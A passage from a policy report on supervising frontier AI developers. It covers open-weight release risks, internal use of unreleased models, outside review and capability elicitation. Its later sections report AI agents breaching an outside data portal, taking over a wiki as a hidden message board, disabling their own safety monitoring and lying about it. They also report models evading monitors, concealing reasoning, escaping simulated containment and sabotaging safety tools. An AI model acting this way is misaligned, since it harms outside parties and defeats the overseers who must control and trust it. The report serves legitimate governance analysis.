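The worst fear is that someone will use a released model to make a biological weapon. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute. If many thousands of people download a model, only one of them has to be willing and able to use it for a weapon, and the developer would have no chance to notice that person's questions.

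There is little public evidence on whether open models can give such help. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025. It would be surprising if the best open models of 2026 were still safely below that level, although overall ability is not the same as ability in biology.

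There is more evidence on hacking, including real attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack over many steps. Security professionals first built such tools for authorised testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models.

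Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, at least for now.

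The NCSC's findings show that attackers have adopted open models, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. The agency didn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. Still, an attack doesn't have to be novel to add risk. If a gang can try every known weakness against ten times as many hospitals for the same money, more hospitals will be harmed.

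Closed developers' records do little to fill the gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's figures probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning is plausible, although OpenAI competes with the companies that publish such models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which researchers gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model reverse-engineered the fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

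### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese companies publish the best open models. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

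Researchers usually express the gap in months, by asking how long ago a closed model first performed as well as today's best open one.

| Source and subject | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
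| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that it has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

The gap also varies with the task. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was the best model at finding flaws in source code, scoring 84.5 percent on the CyberGym benchmark against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which measures the harder job of turning a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 78.0 percent.

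Long operations are harder still. In the UK AISI and CAISI test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so this shows only that the model can attack small, poorly protected systems once someone has given it a way in. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of basic knowledge.

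Defenders can use the gap to prepare. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test. If the recent gap persists, an open model could reach that level by mid-2027. But AISI has warned that past gaps don't show whether open models will match the latest jumps.

### What OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss

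Most developers test the version of a model that they plan to publish, but a determined attacker would use a modified one. Before OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with expert staff, OpenAI's best training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

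They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Then they trained it further in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used expert data and taught it to search the web more effectively. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 challenges from security competitions.

The modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and lost on the other three. Across four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It never beat o3 at hacking, and the extra training made little measurable difference. Neither model could break into the simulated networks without hints.

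OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified gpt-oss did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a skilled attacker might get more out of the model. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still make open models dangerous.

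The small gain in hacking that OpenAI found for one model in 2025 doesn't necessarily apply to newer models. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, using only further training, and its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. In *GLM-5.3*, the page that accompanies the weights, Z.ai says hacking ability developed faster than it expected. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another company with enough skill and computing power might have done something similar. An examiner would want to know how much each new model could improve if someone modified it.

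The government tests of 2026 don't resolve the question either. AISI says it did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its weights were not yet public.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer might prevent some misuse by keeping a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered the training text for some of them. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, a little over 8 percent of the main training set. In another, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computing.

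The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats but about as well on other subjects. The researchers then trained the models as an attacker might, on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted this training, more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

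The filtered model could still use information from a paper pasted into its prompt. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's handling of harmful material, helped prevent this, but no defence stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the paper. The researchers note that an attacker who can find the right paper may not gain much from the model.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to a frontier model that can reason about what is missing. Removing only part of the data may not work at all. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar closed model trained without that reduction.

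Filtering is also likely to be less useful against hacking. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing viruses and still have a good model, but hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which customers want.

### What governments have done since 2024

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The best open models were much weaker then, so its judgement of the risk is out of date.

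The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open-weight releases. According to The Next Web, the voluntary review of frontier models that followed in June 2026 doesn't cover open models so far. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

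The government has in effect followed the advice to collect evidence through CAISI's tests, but it hasn't decided what evidence would make it act. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer publishes a covered model's weights, but the state can't block the release on safety grounds.

### When someone else has already published an equal model

Developers often say that restraint is pointless because people can download equally good models from China. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, supports the warning that "the genie is out of the bottle" for many hacking tasks.

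The argument is sound when equally capable open models are already available. If there are two, a third adds little danger, and blocking it would deprive people of its benefits without stopping any attacker.

The argument that someone else will release an equal model anyway fails when the released model is more capable than any already public. Suppose public access to some capability creates a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a foreign developer will publish an equal model in six months. Publishing now adds about one percentage point of risk, because it exposes the world for an extra half-year. If the foreign model is already out, publishing adds almost nothing. If it is two years away, publishing adds about four points. A developer who relies on this argument has to show that the other model exists, or at least give good reasons to expect it soon.

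The next table applies this to three real releases and a hypothetical one. The first comparison is from OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, and the others use ExploitBench scores.

| Release | Comparison with the best other open models | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | About equal on most biology tests | Mostly |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 32 percent, against 24 for GLM-5.2 | No |
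| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 54 percent, against 32 for Kimi K3 | No |
| Mythos 5, if Anthropic published it | 78 percent, against 54 for GLM-5.3 | No |

An examiner should treat models as equal only if they match on the dangerous task, since models that tie on general benchmarks can differ greatly in their ability to exploit flaws. An equally capable closed model doesn't count, because its provider can still monitor and ban users. Even two open models with the same scores can differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

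A foreign model may also depend on American ones. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, or training its own model on the outputs of Anthropic's. If he is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 might have been weaker or arrived later without Anthropic's models, which makes it harder to argue that the foreign equivalent would have appeared regardless.

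The argument currently holds in most of the cases where an American supervisor has power. American open models mostly follow the Chinese ones, and the supervisor could not realistically stop Z.ai or Moonshot from releasing theirs. The argument would no longer hold if an American company decided to publish a model close to its best closed one.

### Applying the four standards

No authority has ruled on an open-weight release. The table shows how the four standards would apply to a large American developer that has told its supervisor it plans to publish a model's weights.

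| Standard | Model no more capable than existing open ones | Model that sets a new open frontier in a dangerous field |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | No finding if the developer ran the tests it promised | The same, but an MRA if the release would breach its framework and the law lets the supervisor act on a planned breach |
| Common practice | No finding, or an observation if nobody tested a modified version | Observation if nobody tested a modified version, or an MRA if the examiner can link that omission to a foreseeable catastrophe |
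| Added risk | No finding | MRA if evidence shows that the release could reasonably be expected to lead to a catastrophe, otherwise an observation |
| Proof of safety | No finding if the developer shows that the risk is acceptably low, otherwise an observation | Observation unless the developer shows the same, or an MRA if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer |

The commitments standard could be stricter than it looks, because a developer whose framework requires monitoring and access controls for models above some threshold can't publish those models' weights and keep its promise. The standard doesn't prevent release by a developer whose framework has no such requirement.

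On common practice, *Bolam* protects the general decision to publish, since capable developers and many researchers support it. *Bolitho* still requires reasons that fit the particular model. Failure to test a modified version of the model is the clearest candidate for a *Hooper* finding. OpenAI has shown that a developer can run such a test, and the few million dollars of computing it requires is a small part of the cost of a frontier model.

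Safety is hardest to prove for open weights, because most of the usual arguments are unavailable. A developer can't rely on control measures that users can remove, or on good behaviour that they can train away. It has to show that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even after modification. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting the safety case expire if the model improves by more than forecast, but this achieves nothing once the weights are public. The forecast therefore has to cover all the years in which people will still use the weights, and allow for the better tools they will have by then.

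By these standards, three of the examiners would probably make no finding on gpt-oss. An examiner who required proof of safety might ask OpenAI to repeat the hacking tests with better tools before releasing the weights.

GLM-5.3 would be much harder to approve if an American company had built it. An examiner who judges by added risk could point out that it scored 22 points higher than the best existing open model at exploiting flaws, and could cite the NCSC's evidence that attackers adopt cheap open models. The developer could reply that the NCSC has seen nothing novel in these attacks and that ordinary precautions stop nearly all of them. The examiner could defend an MRA if they could describe a realistic attack that would cause more than $1 billion in damage and that existing open models could not carry out. Otherwise, they could only make an observation.

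Z.ai delayed releasing the weights, planning to wait two weeks while it tested the model with selected security partners and strengthened its controls. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people would modify or use the model afterwards. Stronger refusals would therefore achieve little, but the delay could still have been useful if software makers used it to repair flaws. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. To judge whether two weeks was long enough, a supervisor would first ask how many of those flaws had been fixed.

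## Internal use of new models without outside review

Z.ai could keep using GLM-5.3 internally while withholding the weights. Every frontier developer has a period of internal use like this, which can last weeks or months. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Neither California nor New York requires outside review of a model before such use begins.

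### What developers do with unreleased models

Inside AI companies, new models mostly write software. By January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents inside leading companies completing software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to check.

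Developers also use models to analyse experiments and help design later models. Amodei has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A fault in an internal model could therefore carry over into later public products.

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, who collected these statements in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Companies commonly give researchers a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They may also let a model read their private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Companies have good reasons for this, since a researcher who studies dangerous behaviour needs a model that doesn't refuse, and a company knows its employees far better than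 its customers. But tests of the version on sale may reveal little about the version that staff use.

### How internal use could cause harm

An agent could act against its instructions. METR is mainly concerned about a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Apollo Research points out that the danger depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors agents everywhere they work.

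Someone could also steal the model, or an insider could misuse it. A thief who got the helpful-only version would not have to remove any refusals, and defenders might not know the model existed. An employee with enough access could use an internal system to cause harm by changing its standing instructions.

The third danger is that a company speeds up its own research while outsiders can't see it. METR staff studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times the old rate.

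Public models alone give a weaker signal of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Faster research is not a catastrophe in itself, and it brings useful products sooner. But at twice the old rate, a company makes six months of progress in three, which halves the time people have to prepare for its models.

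### What California and New York require

Internal use does not count as deployment in either state, so a developer owes no public report on a model that only its own staff use. But Kwon and Casper identify several separate duties for large developers:

- The safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally".
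- It must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months. (California's statute also lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule.)
- When it reports a critical safety incident, it must note whether internal use was involved.

The law therefore provides for a review before extensive use, but the developer conducts it and the state learns about it later. If a six-week period of internal use starts at a random point in a 13-week quarter, there is a 7 in 13 (54 percent) chance that no summary falls due during that period. In that case, the company would announce the model before the state received any summary covering it.

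Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could call six weeks of daily use by hundreds of engineers an extended trial, and an official would have no statutory number to cite against it. Kwon and Casper also worry about gradual change. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further on company code and giving it new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company decides for itself whether any single change was big enough to disclose.

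The summaries are hard to check because the developer doesn't have to send the underlying test results. Two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much a summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it would have left a reader less worried than the evidence justified. An official who received only a summary could be misled in the same way.

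One advantage of New York's law over California's is that large developers must register with the state and renew every two years. Officials can use the registrations to see which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running. New York's law has no equivalent to California's protections for employees who report dangers, or to its requirement for an anonymous reporting channel.

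### The unsettled reach of the EU AI Act

An AI system comes under the EU's AI Act when a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". The duties for general-purpose models, however, begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, under which a developer places its model on the market if it builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. Nearly every useful internal model has tools and connections to company systems, so on this reading the Act covers most of them.

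But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exclusion for an AI research assistant, but an official could reply that a model that helps build next year's commercial model is essential to a product. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper think commercial model development should not qualify.

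Even on the broad reading, European officials would get little detail. Under the Code of Practice, a developer submits its detailed model report when it places the model on the market. For a model that never leaves the company, officials would mainly have the general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

### The incidents OpenAI published

Incident reports come even later, after something has gone wrong. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Some of the year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, began in capability tests.

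In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another late disclosure. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks, and OpenAI seems to have known for months before it told the public.

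In October OpenAI disclosed two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These cases support only limited conclusions, because OpenAI published them itself and nobody outside knows how many millions of tasks its agents completed without trouble. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software. But the delays matter regardless of motive. Even California, which has the longer deadline of the two states, allows only 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A break-in with minor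 direct effects probably would not count as a critical safety incident at all. A supervisor with continuing access could have learned of the Medicare breach in June.

### METR's pilot at four companies

The best evidence that outsiders can review internal use comes from a pilot that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote a joint public report.

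METR asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It assessed means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, and found that the agents were strong programmers but much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. It assessed motive largely from real incidents. Agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or make it look finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

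To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' monitoring, which had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, acting as a misbehaving model, and got past the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, as it can monitor a model's written reasoning. METR inferred that it would be very hard for models of that time to defeat the monitors.

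METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

METR openly acknowledges the pilot's limits. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could redact facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says it designed the process this way partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

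METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By early December it had apparently not published a second report on all four companies, though it had done more work at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that part of this work was a review limited to Anthropic's internal risk report. The table compares the terms.

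| METR's review | What METR could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | Companies could redact their own facts or withdraw, but could not veto the report |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, published October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
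| Research acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Staff interviews and data on computing, benchmarks and AI use | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say that it had |

Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in a company's reasoning. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk.

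### Monitoring is getting harder

METR's fairly reassuring conclusion in spring depended on the most capable models being unable to do long chains of reasoning without writing them out, which let companies monitor hard tasks.

That condition is weakening. In December 2026 Britain's AISI reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When AISI's researchers told models to escape from weak simulated containment, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

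AISI's findings don't show that internal agents are trying to evade oversight, because models that escape when told to may not be inclined to do so on their own. But a company that relied on METR's spring conclusion in December would be using evidence about older models, so an annual review would be too slow. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

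### Security, delay and scarce reviewers

Developers have a serious security objection to outside review, because every reviewer is another person spies can target. METR (2026) describes two incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit, and in May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

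Having reviewers work inside the company, as Bennett proposes for examiners, removes much of this risk. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Reviewers who work this way still learn valuable secrets, so a supervisor would have to vet them and keep some of their findings confidential.

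Delay is a harder problem. Staff may want to use a new model the day training ends, and some uses, such as finding flaws in the company's own security, make everyone safer. A company could also lose its lead during a long wait if competitors abroad face no review. But it could start with low-risk uses while reviewers examine the riskier ones, and reviewers who already know its systems would need less time.

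Anthropic has in effect conceded that it can tolerate a short wait. In November 2026 it announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive also calls for laws on embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement (Amodei, 2026). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

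In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic can continue the same research with its previous model. The announced wait also doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Still, 14 days include ten working days, the same time METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and a supervisor could use them for a focused review.

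The shortage of qualified people may be less severe than it sounds. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about 12 people working 46 weeks each. Covering the three areas that GovAI recommends (monitoring, security controls and alignment) might take 36 people, the size of a small agency. Money is available for this kind of work, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But few people have the skills, and the companies want to hire them too.

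Many of those people also know each other. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to mandatory review, because a statute could give reviewers authority and impose rules on conflicts of interest.

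### When does "use" begin?

A rule that requires review before internal use has to specify when that use begins, and there may be no single point when it does. An engineer might try an unfinished model on Monday, a team might adopt it the next week, and the company might depend on it a month later. Kwon and Casper warn that too broad a rule would burden ordinary research, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

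A supervisor could avoid the problem by tying review to what a model is allowed to do. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from bank capital rules to propose a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do. The measure multiplies the computing used to train the model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems.

Suppose a company raises a model's autonomy score from 0.2 to 0.8 by letting it work unattended, and its reach score from 0.1 to 0.5 by connecting it to more systems. The measure, which is the product of the two scores, rises 20-fold, from 0.02 to 0.40, although the model's weights haven't changed. These scores are invented, and Mehta describes the measure as an estimate. A simpler rule might work as well. It would require a review before the company let a new model start training runs, change its own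 monitoring or act unattended on the internet. Permissions like these leave dated records, so an examiner could check when each began.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some opponents of tighter rules fear that the rules would encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves, leaving the public, AI researchers and the security teams who must defend against AI with far weaker tools. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff are already debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

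The fear is well founded for rules that apply only at release, because a company can escape those rules by not releasing the model. It is a poor argument against reviewing internal use, because review would remove the advantage of withholding a model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. But review would not give the public access to the model. If a model were too dangerous to sell but safe enough for staff, the supervisor might press the company to share it with selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

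### Applying the four standards

No authority has ruled on internal use without outside review. The table applies the standards to a large developer whose new model is substantially more capable than its last one. It covers a limited trial, in which a few staff use the model in a sealed environment, and wide use, in which the model can change company code and start training runs.

| Standard | Limited trial | Wide use |
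|---|---|---|
| Commitments | No finding | No finding if the developer first completed the assessment it promised, otherwise an MRA |
| Common practice | No finding | Observation if no outsider regularly reviews internal use |
| Added risk | No finding | Observation, or an MRA if evidence links a particular weakness to a foreseeable catastrophe |
| Proof of safety | No finding if the developer shows that containment will hold, otherwise an observation | Observation unless the developer shows that the risk is acceptably low, or an MRA if the law puts the burden of proof on the developer |

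Under the commitments standard, an examiner would check the developer's own thresholds for a matter requiring attention (MRA). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An examiner would ask what Anthropic had promised to do at that threshold and whether it had done it, since low risk would not excuse a broken promise.

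Common practice changed during 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that leading companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since brought in METR and that OpenAI has announced a pilot with Apollo. A developer that allowed no regular outside review would now need a reason that satisfies *Bolitho*. Security concerns alone would hardly be enough, because competitors have found a way to manage them. No developer commonly seeks outside approval before each internal use, so an examiner who wanted that would need the *Hooper* argument that the whole industry has neglected an available precaution that imposes little burden. Review is available, but waiting for approval before every new use might be a considerable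 burden.

An examiner who judges by added risk would have had little basis for an MRA in spring, given METR's conclusions. By December the basis was stronger, because OpenAI's agents had weakened monitoring and, in separate incidents, had broken into outside systems. If a developer let a much stronger model alter the software that monitors it, an examiner could describe how that might lead to a very damaging attack. The MRA would address the weak monitoring, which the developer could fix without bringing in outside reviewers.

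For Mythos Preview, the ruling on commitments would depend on dates. SB 53 was already in force, so an examiner would ask when internal use became extensive, what the model could do by then, and whether Anthropic had already reviewed its risk assessment. If Anthropic had, the examiner would make no finding and could not fairly hold the company to pledges the industry made in September. If the assessment came later, Anthropic would have broken its framework, which could support an MRA even if the model had done no harm.

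## Deliberately drawing out dangerous capabilities

Some of the riskiest internal use occurs when developers deliberately test how much harm a new model could do. Before a release, they try to get the model to break into computers or plan a biological attack under test conditions. In July 2026, one such test at OpenAI ended in a real break-in at another company.

### Why developers look for the worst

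A weak test shows only what a model did on one occasion, while decisions about safeguards depend on what it could do for someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model refuses nine out of ten requests to help with an attack, and succeeds at half of the ones it accepts. A tester who asks once has a 5 percent chance of seeing it succeed. A criminal who asks 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), and a criminal who has removed the refusals has a 50 percent chance on the first attempt. A developer that planned its safeguards around the 5 percent figure would protect the public badly.

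Elicitation covers four activities. For models of similar ability, the risk generally rises from one to the next.

The mildest method is to give the model better prompts and tools. Testers let it run code, try a task many times or reason for longer. The model itself doesn't change, and a customer could do much of this too.

Testers may also use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, or switch off the filters that block dangerous ones. Either change removes protections but leaves the model's skills the same.

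Training a model further in a harmful skill can make it more dangerous than anything the company sells. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model further in biology and hacking.

Finally, researchers build models with bad traits, such as dishonesty, to learn how the traits arise and whether safety tests would catch them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025, in which researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. Researchers can limit the danger by using a weak model, but they may still get traits they didn't plan.

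### When leaving it out is imprudent

A developer that avoids drawing out dangerous capabilities is not necessarily being careful. Most of the safety frameworks METR compared describe trying to bring out a model's full capabilities. A large developer that promised this but tested only the public version, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, would breach California's SB 53.

Failing to test for dangerous capabilities can be imprudent even if a developer never promised to do it. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July incident that it runs hacking tests without its usual filters to measure what a model can really do and to design suitable safeguards. If a test underestimates the model, the safeguards will be too weak for every user. Nobody notices the underestimate on the day of the test, whereas an accident during a more demanding test makes headlines. A manager who worried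 only about headlines would therefore test too little, particularly as drawing out a model's capabilities well can take weeks.

### The test that reached Hugging Face

The July test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks and ran without the filters that protect its products. The test environment gave them no direct access to the internet.

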